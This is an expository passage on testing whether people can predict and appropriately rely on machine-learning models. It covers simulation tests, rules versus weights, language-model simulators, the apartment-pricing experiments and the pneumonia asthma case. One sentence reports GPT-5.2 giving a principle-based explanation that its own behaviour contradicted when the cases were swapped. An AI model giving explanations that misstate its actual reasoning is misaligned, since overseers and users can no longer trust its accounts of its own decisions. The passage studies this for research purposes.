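The group without the card shows how much people can work out from a few examples and their own experience. *ReShap* (2026) describes a test without such a group. Fifty people used a decision tree to work out which move it would choose in situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Their accuracy shows whether people can follow the tree, but not how much better they do than someone who only knows the game.

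Hase and Bansal explain that people must be tested on new cases and must answer every question. Many explanations include the model's prediction, so a person asked to predict an explained case can read off the answer. If people may skip cases, an explanation that covers only a few of them can score well because people answer only those few.

The test conditions should match those on the ward. If nurses will work from memory, they should put the card away for part of the test. The analysis also has to account for how each nurse's answers resemble each other. Because of this, thirty nurses who answer twenty questions each provide 600 answers, but much less information than 600 nurses who answer one each.

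Asking people to state the model's rule is also useful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment that did this after a forward test, with explanations of varying correctness. When the explanations were 100 percent correct, 14 participants could state the rule, compared with 17 at 85 percent, 4 at 70 percent and 2 at 55 percent. Being able to state the rule generally went with predicting well, though not for everyone. A nurse who has learned the pattern but can't describe it may use the card well yet struggle to explain a score to a patient.

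### The guessing trap

People who know the subject can do well on a simulation test without knowing anything about the model. An accurate model usually gives the right answer, so anyone who guesses the right answer usually matches the model.

Suppose the readmission model is correct for 90 percent of patients, and one participant, who already knows which patients came back, ignores the card and always gives the true outcome. On 100 ordinary patients, the participant's answers match the model's 90 times. If the test has 50 patients the model got right and 50 it got wrong, the answers match only 50 times, no better than tossing a coin.

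Real participants know less than this. If a participant is right about a share k of patients, the model is right about a share a, and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement on yes-or-no predictions is:

k × a + (1 − k) × (1 − a)

The table compares three participants:

| Participant | Agreement on ordinary patients | Agreement when the model errs on half |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every true outcome, ignores the card | 90% | 50% |
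| Is right about 80% of outcomes, ignores the card | 74% | 50% |
| Follows the card, with a slip on 5% of patients | 95% | 95% |

On ordinary patients, following the card looks only slightly better than knowing the outcomes, but in the balanced test the difference is 45 percentage points. Finding enough of the model's mistakes takes a large set of records, since a model that is 90 percent accurate makes about 50 errors in 500 patients.

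Hase and Bansal went further and used equal numbers of correct flags, false flags, correct non-flags and missed cases. The model therefore flagged exactly half the cases, so a participant who always answered "yes" would also do no better than guessing. In their counterfactual test, half the edits left the prediction unchanged, so repeating the original prediction was no better than guessing either.

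A person's score on a balanced test, where half the model's outputs are wrong, can differ from how often they will predict the model correctly on the ward. Suppose a nurse sometimes overrides the card when its answer looks wrong, and so predicts 96 percent of the model's correct outputs but only 76 percent of its errors. The nurse's balanced score is 86 percent. If the model is correct for 90 percent of ordinary patients, the nurse would predict its output for 94 percent of them (0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 76). The builder should report results separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs, so that readers can calculate either figure.

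Researchers can also measure participants' knowledge of the subject directly. In a study of image models that identify birds, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports how often participants chose the species that the model predicted and, separately, how often they chose the true one. For models with a numerical output, a simpler remedy is to ask for the exact number. A nurse may know from clinical experience that a patient is at high risk, but not that the card gives 24 percent.

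### Do explanations help? Hase and Bansal's results

Hase and Bansal applied these precautions to explanations of neural networks. One network judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one case, here with five features.
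- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the same prediction whenever it applies.
- Prototype shows the most similar of a set of stored examples. It comes from a network built to classify by such comparisons.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that ends with a different prediction.
- Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 cases with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases without looking back. Next they studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with its true label and the network's prediction, and predicted the network's output for an edited version of the case. They repeated this with an explanation of the original prediction. The table shows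 the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 63% | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| LIME | +1 | +11 | +6 | +5 |
| Anchor | +2 | +5 | +1 | +6 |
| Prototype | +4 | +2 | −3 | +10 |
| Decision Boundary | −2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |
| Composite | +4 | 0 | −2 | +7 |

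Of these changes, only LIME's on census records and Prototype's on counterfactual questions were statistically significant. The margins of error were between 8 and 13 points, so the study could have missed useful effects. But with 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent level, about one would appear significant by chance even if no explanation worked.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants were also seeing the same material and answering the same questions for the second time. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much the repetition helped.

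Counterfactual questions can be hard to answer because the edit may remove the words an explanation relies on. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". Replacing that word with "teary" and changing two others made the prediction negative. Anchor's rule applied only when "bittersweet" was present, so it gave no guidance about the edited sentence. Across all the explanations, 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

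Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. There was no evidence that they predicted more accurately when they gave higher ratings. For the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points. The Composite explanations were among the best rated but didn't clearly improve predictions. A hospital therefore can't replace a simulation test by asking nurses whether they find the card clear.

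### Weights against decision-tree rules

*Rules or Weights?*, by Rawshan, Wang and Lim, is the largest recent comparison of the two main forms of small model. Its 340 online participants each answered 40 forward and 40 counterfactual questions, and the paper reports 27,600 trials in total. Another 300 people failed the comprehension questions at the start and did not take part, so the results cover only people who could already read the displays.

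Participants had to predict how a neural network would sort either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The screen showed an approximation of the network. Some participants saw weights, some saw a decision tree, and the rest saw one or the other at random on each trial. The researchers chose cases in which the approximation agreed with the network 90 percent of the time, so a participant who followed it perfectly would have scored 90 percent on the forward questions. To limit the use of prior knowledge, the researchers labeled the outcomes "Type 1" and "Type 2".

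Participants could see the explanation in half of the comparison and worked from memory in the other half. With the tree in view, they correctly predicted 78.7 percent of the network's outputs for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine. Without it, they predicted 63.9 percent for both. People who had learned the weights did not do significantly worse from memory. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree did better than those who could see the weights, who predicted 65.6 percent. For wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned the weights (72.3 percent) than if they had learned the tree (63.9 percent). The size of the tree or the number of weights made no significant difference within the small range tested.

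Every participant saw an explanation on some trials and learned the network's answer after every forward question, so the trials without an explanation tested memory. Those trials can't show how well people would have done if they had never seen the weights or the tree. The study therefore compares the two forms of explanation but doesn't measure how much either one helps.

### How people reason with each form

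Before the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they answered similar questions. They identified seven strategies. For forward questions, people with weights used one of two:

- They multiplied and added roughly, concentrating on the features with the largest effects.
- They skipped the arithmetic and judged from each weight's sign and from how high the feature's value looked on a bar.

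People with a tree followed the path from the top, comparing one value with one cut-off at a time.

This difference helps explain why rules were harder to recall. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to remember the first feature, its cut-off and which branch to take, then the same details for the next question. One wrong detail can lead to the wrong leaf. The same feature may also appear twice with different cut-offs, and one student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72. With weights, a person who has forgotten the numbers may still remember that alcohol pushes a wine strongly towards Type 2. Feedback after each case can refine that impression, but it doesn't directly restore a forgotten cut-off.

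Counterfactual questions asked participants to change one feature so that the network's prediction would flip. They used four strategies:

- With weights, some worked backwards through the sum. One student needed to lower the total by 290, saw that height had a weight of 90, and concluded that height had to fall by a little over 3.
- Others with weights picked a feature that they remembered as influential and moved it until the prediction seemed likely to change.
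- With a tree, people moved a feature across a cut-off, usually at the top of the tree or just above the leaf.
- With either form, some repeated a change that they had made before, whether or not it suited the new case.

For wine, participants with weights succeeded in 43.6 percent of trials, and those with a tree succeeded in 26.8 percent. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. These figures aren't directly comparable with the forward scores, because guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but may rarely find a change that works.

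Even so, the counterfactual task was harder in several ways. People had to reason from a desired output back to an input, and they got no feedback on their changes. In a model with weights, the largest realistic change to a feature might not be enough to change the prediction. In a decision tree, crossing a cut-off near the top leads to a different set of questions, which may end in the same prediction.

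Part of the difficulty came from using the tree as a stand-in for the network. A change that just crosses the tree's cut-off flips the tree's prediction, but the network may switch at a different value. Participants with trees made smaller changes, perhaps because they remembered exact cut-offs, so this mismatch may have affected them more. If a hospital used the tree itself to make predictions, any change that flipped the tree's prediction would be correct. The 26.8 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how well people can answer counterfactual questions about a tree that makes the decisions.

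Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of a participant, with limited memory and a penalty for time spent thinking. After they fitted it to each person's answers, its average accuracy in the forward conditions was typically within 2 percentage points of people's. In these simulations, judging from signs and bars worked much better than rough arithmetic for wine (73 percent against 48), while arithmetic worked better for mushrooms (63 percent against 53). Simulated participants using trees repeated an old change in about 43 percent of counterfactual trials, because it was quick. These figures are estimates from the fitted model, since nobody observed which strategy each of the 340 people used. The researchers recommend the model for developing ideas about explanations, but still want those ideas tested with real users.

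### Why earlier studies disagree

Earlier comparisons of rules and weights gave conflicting results, partly because the tests differed. Marco Ribeiro and others, who introduced Anchor in 2018, found that its rules helped people predict more precisely and with less effort. But they let people decline to answer, which favours narrow rules that apply to few cases. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, and on census records only LIME's weights had a clear benefit. Anchor's gain of 5 points and LIME's of 11 both had margins of error of almost 9, so this result doesn't prove that weights are better than rules.

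Trees had the advantage in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, but people there had to multiply decimals to use the logistic regressions. In the study by Rawshan and colleagues, people could judge from bars without doing any arithmetic. The less linear effects in the mushroom data probably favoured trees too, although the mushroom tree may also have been easier to use because it had two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

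### Language models in place of participants

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to replace participants with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes algorithms trained to do a participant's task using a given kind of explanation. It compares the algorithms' scores with people's, using Hase and Bansal's results for forward simulation. More recent work gives the task to a language model, which needs no special training.

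Poché and colleagues examined what such simulators respond to. The simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers, which did tasks such as guessing a person's occupation from a biography or the emotion in a comment. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases. Each simulator received a description of the task and, depending on the condition, examples of the classifier's predictions and explanations of them. The explanations named concepts that the classifier used, gave weights for words, or justified the prediction in a sentence.

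A simulator that always gave the true label would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had only the task description and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier. To reach 0.7, a simulator that matches all the correct predictions must also match 40 percent of the errors:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

A likely reason is that some texts are ambiguous and mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way. People can also make the same mistakes as a model, for example when an unusual patient record misleads both a nurse and the readmission model. Balancing the test cases doesn't fully remove the guessing trap, so a comparison group is still necessary.

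Explanations changed the simulators' answers little. They brought small gains with three of the four language models, and the pattern reversed with the fourth. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. To distinguish dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs against the class. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators probably classify most texts themselves and adjust only slightly for the explanation. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most in distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the label is hard to guess from the text.

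An earlier version of the method tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a simulator couldn't use its own judgement until it knew what the labels meant. But an explanation can reveal their meaning. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation that only linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method, because the simulator could again classify the texts itself.

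The same leak could happen with people. If a test labels readmission "Type 1", but the card shows that emergency admissions and living alone count towards Type 1, a nurse will soon work out what the label means and can then guess from experience.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for automated tests:

- Include more of the model's errors than would occur naturally.
- Add an explanation that only leaks the labels, and distrust any method that does no better.
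- Use several language models, prefer the more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose tasks that are new or hard to solve from general knowledge.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task themselves.

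### Predicting language models from their own explanations

Researchers use the same kind of test to find out whether a language model's account of its own answer helps others to predict it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from tables of real data on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five other language models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

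(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent, the result is 8 ÷ 30, or 27 percent. The 18 models' explanations scored between 11 and 37 percent. However, in about 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not actively intervening, but when the men and women swapped places, it steered the car into the men.

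Most of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the measure fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, step-by-step reasoning from one model improved a machine judge's predictions of that model by 24 points and its predictions of other models by 18 points on average. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the question, which any competent model could have supplied.

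*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that such tests overlook the randomness in a language model's answers, which can differ when the same question is repeated. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect for two models. A predictor that knew each model's most likely answer to every question could have achieved at most 78 percent of the possible improvement for one model and 91 percent for the other. Each model's explanations achieved about 35 percent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

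Explanations have helped people predict a model's answers much less than they have helped other models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question. Language models acting as judges improved by about 15 to 30 points in the wider experiment, which also covered explanations from two other models. On the questions that people answered, the model judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The sample was small, but a builder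 who relied only on model judges would have expected the explanations to help people far more than they did.

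## Checking whether following the model helps people decide and catch its errors

A nurse who can predict the readmission card's score exactly may still make poor decisions with it. The hospital wants nurses to rely on the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and a simulation test measures neither. Advocates of small models often assume that people who can simulate a model can also do both, because seeing how it works should help them see where it fails. Experiments in which people made quick judgements have given this assumption little support. The best-known case supporting it comes from medicine, where experts had time to examine a whole model.

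### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. One version of the model used only two of these facts:

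price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used all eight. Some participants saw the formula with its coefficients, while others saw only the predictions. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model looked rather than from what it predicted.

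The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and another 252 who had no model. They practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had strange layouts. One of them, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at

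$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

This is far too high, because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. The researchers didn't predict which group would do better here. People who understood the model might notice its mistake, but they might also trust it more.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. The third and fourth, with 1,000 and 800 people, changed the procedure to help explain the results. The table gives approximate differences between groups in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

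| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's output: visible two-feature formula against the other three groups | 0.9 lower | 1.0 lower | Not asked | Not asked |
| Distance from the model's price on ordinary apartments: visible two-feature against hidden eight-feature | Not significant (under 0.1) | Not significant (under 0.1) | Not significant (under 0.1) | Not compared |
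| Distance from the model's price on the three-bathroom apartment: visible against hidden formula | 0.2 closer | 0.3 closer | Not significant (almost 0) | 0.4 closer without a warning |

People who could see the two-feature formula were much better at guessing its output, but they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. Participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying the model's price.

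On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's excessive price. The effect was modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the formula would be closer to the model's price than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55 percent of the time in the first experiment and 60 percent in the second. The other strange apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. In both experiments, people with a model made larger errors on this apartment than people without one, and those who saw a formula made larger errors than those who didn't.

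People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst of the four groups at guessing the model's output, and their estimates for ordinary apartments were the least accurate. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, but it came out the same way in both experiments. Showing people a formula that is too long to use can do harm, since these participants would have done better without it.

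### Why people missed the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. One was information overload, because people busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The other was anchoring, the tendency for a number already in view to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's output still on the screen. Those who could see the two-feature formula had usually worked out the model's high prediction correctly, so the number on their screen was high. Those who couldn't see a formula often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed its output too low, which happened to pull their final estimate in the right direction.

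In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about the model. They then went through the apartments again with its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,200,000 has a weight of advice of 300,000 ÷ 600,000 = 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also didn't depend on whether participants believed the hidden model's predictions came from a model or a human expert.

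This time, people who could see a formula were no worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. This could be because participants had looked at each apartment before any coefficients could distract them, or because the number on their screen was now their own first estimate.

The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. Participants all had the two-feature model and no longer guessed its output, so they had no guess to anchor on. Those who saw the formula still stayed closer to the excessive price, so that anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Estimates were generally better with the message, and for the three-bathroom apartment the gap between people who saw the formula and people who didn't disappeared.

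The result fits the idea that the formula drew attention away from the apartment. "Overload" may be too strong a word, because the formula contained only three numbers. Besides directing attention, the message told people to adjust their estimates. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap was about half as large with the message as without it. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that it was zero.

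A hospital could easily apply the same remedy by having its software flag unusual patients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model, and the third experiment gives this some support. Another of their suggestions, hiding the model's workings until a user asks for them, still needs to be tested.

The participants were members of the public with a few minutes' practice, and they used one kind of model for one task. People with the two-feature formula could also see six facts that it ignored, and might have followed it more closely if they had known that adding those facts hardly improved its predictions. A nurse who uses the same card every day may stop being distracted by it. Still, the experiments had enough participants to show that people can become much better at predicting a model's output without becoming better at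 using the model.

### Choosing the more accurate of two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked whether explanations help people judge a whole model instead of a single prediction. They showed 796 online participants explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices, and had them say which would be more accurate in practice. Both models had to predict prices in New York. One was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

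Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features, with 1 to 19 bars. The number of bars had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly. The estimated effect was 0.02 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

The type of explanation mattered somewhat more, but a control group makes those results hard to read as a success. Some participants saw random bars that contained no information about either model:

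| Source of the bars | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature | 61.6% |
| Random numbers | 54.8% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.2% |
| Ridge coefficients | 50.9% |

People shown random bars should have been right half the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect these people picked the model with the smaller error on the screen, although the instructions warned against it. On one of the two versions of the data, that shortcut gave the right answer in six trials out of ten, and these people were right 60 percent of the time.

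These results are weak evidence against small models, because the researchers varied the number of features each chart displayed, not the size of the model behind it. And if informative coefficients help people no more than random numbers do, showing fewer of them is unlikely to help. The experiment does show that even if showing few features helps people guess a model's output, it doesn't necessarily help them judge the model's quality, even when the participants are similar and the task is also about housing prices.

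### Simple models in schools and housing

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited people closer to the intended users, with 168 from schools and 168 from property rental and leasing. The school workers saw models that predict whether a student will fail, so that the school can offer tutoring. The property workers saw models that predict whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors know which houses to inspect.

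Each participant used one simple model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without SHAP charts. For each model, they saw an overview of which features mattered most to it. For the simple model, they also saw the tree diagram or the linear formula. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the feature most important to the model overall.

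On average, participants did not do significantly better with the simple models than with the forests on either task. They also rated the simple models as more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works, much as they can use a television.

However, results differed widely within each group. In the housing survey, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than the output of the linear model or the forest without charts. They did about as well with the forest and its SHAP charts as with the tree. Averaging the two simple models together and the two forests together cancelled out much of this variation.

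People can misread a tree when asked to name its most important feature. In the housing survey, 71 of the 84 people with the linear formula and 75 of the 88 with SHAP charts named the same feature, the grade of the house. The 76 people with the tree split mainly among three features, which got 30, 24 and 20 votes. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the feature at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom, even when the overview had told them otherwise. Some participants may also have misread the question and named the most important feature for the individual house. A hospital that gives nurses a tree should warn them that the first question isn't necessarily the one that matters most.

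About a third of participants reported being confused. In the education survey, these people did much worse at predicting a model's output, except with the forest that came without charts. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that extra information can harm people who find it confusing. Difficulty with such tasks may also cause both the confusion and the mistakes.

The study can't show that a black box serves these workers equally well. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, and a teacher who sees a student's poor grades can often guess that a model will predict failure. More questions about cases the models got wrong would have separated such guesses from knowledge of the model. The researchers also point out that no real student or house depended on the answers. Participants spent about ten minutes on the survey and never had to decide who should get tutoring.

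### When people prefer longer explanations

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reviews several earlier studies in which people judged larger models to be more understandable. In a 2011 study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, 100 students compared pairs of trees and rule sets. The students found the larger models more comprehensible when the subject was labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, but preferred the smaller ones for contact lenses, which they knew less about. Igor Kononenko reported in 1993 that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short, and preferred a display that gave a weight to every fact about the patient.

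Other studies in the review measured performance and found the reverse. Johan Huysmans and others found that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident, though this was less clear in parts of their study. The findings conflict less if we separate comprehensibility from plausibility, as Fürnkranz and colleagues propose. In their terms, one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

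Fürnkranz and colleagues tested how plausible people found rules, using pairs that were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases but differed in length. One short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The longer rule in that pair listed four conditions about the gills, stalk, rings and spores. In the first experiment, 258 online workers gave 1,002 judgements about which rule in a pair was more plausible. The table shows the correlation between how much longer a rule was and people's preference for it, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

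| Subject of the rules | Correlation | After a quiz on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 (not significant) | Not reported |
| Film ratings | −0.01 (not significant) | Not reported |

Shorter rules had no advantage on any subject, and people preferred longer ones on two. One possible reason is that an extra detail can make a description more convincing even though it makes it less likely to be true. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, 85 percent of their participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

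Some people may also read "and" as adding groups together, as in "friends and colleagues". A second experiment therefore quizzed participants to check they understood that every condition had to hold. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The quiz also screened out many more people (44 percent instead of 13 percent for mushrooms), so those who remained may have been more careful in other ways.

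Another experiment showed people how many films each rule covered and how many it was right about. For example, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 percent) and the alternative for 29 of 55 (53 percent). People generally favoured rules with higher percentages, and the number of films had no detectable effect on their preferences, although a percentage based on 55 films is much less certain than one based on 995. Long rules often have high percentages because they cover only a few cases, so users may favour the less reliable rule.

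These preferences, like the ratings that Hase and Bansal collected, are a poor guide to how well people can use a rule, and so is stated confidence. In the first apartment experiment, people who could see the two-feature formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature formula, but they followed the model no more closely. In the second experiment, even the difference in confidence wasn't significant.

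Preferences still matter because they affect whether people use a model. In the apartment experiments, every model improved people's estimates of ordinary prices. If staff would accept a small model but refuse a black box, the small model could improve decisions because they would use it. If doctors find a three-line rule too crude to take seriously, as Kononenko's doctors did, a slightly longer rule may help more.

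### What experts found in the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, recalls that neural networks were the most accurate, but the team chose logistic regression because it didn't consider neural networks safe to use on patients. A model made of if-then rules learned from the data had included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Lipton describes this misleading pattern, which arose because intensive treatment had protected the patients with asthma. A neural network could learn the same pattern from the same records without anyone being able to see it.

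*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to pneumonia with an additive model. It was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The model's graphs showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway (Caruana, 2022).

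Caruana argues that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. The asthma effect belongs in the model if an insurer is using it to predict how many patients will die under current treatment, but not if a doctor is using it to decide whom to treat.

Experts can also repair a model of this kind one piece at a time. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for doing so. One edit to the asthma graph gives patients with asthma an average risk. This is a cautious change, since their true risk without extra care may be higher than average. Another edit smooths a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 81 and 87. One of the edits reduced accuracy by only 0.0004, but accuracy on the old records can't show whether the asthma edit made the model safer.

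The additive model was useful to its inspectors because they could read it one graph at a time. Working out one patient's risk would mean reading a value from every graph and adding them, which is too much for a nurse who has only a minute. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but not simulatable for that nurse. The case therefore supports models with separate, meaningful parts more than it supports very small models.

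The pneumonia case doesn't contradict the apartment experiments either, because the people and the task were different. The pneumonia researchers had time to study the model before anyone used it. They asked whether any part of it could harm patients, and they knew enough medicine to be suspicious when it treated asthma as protective. The apartment participants had to price one property after another. Nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula, and they had little reason to wonder how it would price an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

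The apartment experiments also contain a small example of successful auditing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues devised their strange apartments by reading the formula, noticing the large coefficient for bathrooms, and working out where it would go wrong. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula thus helped the researchers find its weaknesses, although it distracted participants who were using it to estimate prices.

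The pneumonia case is weaker evidence than a trial would be. It shows that readable models can reveal a dangerous pattern, but nobody knows how many other faults the experts missed. No second team searched a black box for the same faults with software that varies one feature at a time, and that method might also have exposed the asthma effect. People could spot the problem in the graphs only because they already knew that asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous, so a fault that matched doctors' expectations would be much harder to notice.

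### What to measure

Before claiming that the readmission card helps nurses, the hospital should compare the decisions of three groups: nurses with no model, nurses who see only the score, and nurses who see the score and the card. Without the score-only group, the hospital can't tell whether any improvement came from the card or just from having a prediction. It should also work out how well the model would do if everyone always followed it.

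The results should distinguish cases where the model is right from cases where it is wrong. In an invented trial, the model is right for 90 percent of patients, and nurses agree with it or overrule it:

correct decisions = 0.9 × (share of right predictions followed) + 0.1 × (share of wrong predictions overruled)

| Group | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | Correct decisions |
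|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 92% | 40% | 86.8% |
| Score and card | 96% | 25% | 88.9% |
| Always follow the model | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

Nurses with the card make more correct decisions overall but catch fewer of the model's errors. Whether the card has helped depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the model's errors include sending very ill patients home without follow-up, the hospital may prefer the nurses without the card, who catch 40 percent of the errors. In this example, both groups would have made more correct decisions by always following the model, as people would have done with ordinary apartments.

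A random sample of patients may contain too few of the formula's errors to measure how often nurses catch them. The hospital can add more cases that the formula gets wrong, as in a simulation test, and then weight the results to match the normal error rate. It should also add unusual patients on whom the formula is likely to fail, such as someone whose long stay was caused only by a delay in finding a care home. With these patients, the hospital can test whether a warning, or a rule that nurses record their own judgement first, would help more than the card does.

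Like a simulation test, the trial should match conditions on the ward, and it should last long enough for nurses to get used to the card. The hospital should report nurses' opinions of the card separately from the quality of their decisions.

A claim that a model helps auditors needs its own test. The hospital could make copies of the model with known faults, such as a reversed sign on one feature or an effect like that of asthma. Some auditors would read the model while others probed a black-box version with software. The hospital would then count the faults each group finds, the false alarms it raises and the hours it takes. Some of the planted faults should look medically reasonable, because an expert reading the model is most likely to miss those.

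## Applying sparsity and simulation to neural networks

The models discussed so far fit on a card or a few sheets of paper, but a large neural network is so big that working through a single prediction by hand could take centuries. A small model can't replace it, since nobody has found a short formula that can write computer code or recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

Researchers therefore try to follow only part of such a network. Some make one stage of the network sparse. Others look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. A person may be able to work through that part, but someone also has to check that the whole network produces the behaviour in the same way.

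### Neurons, weights and activations

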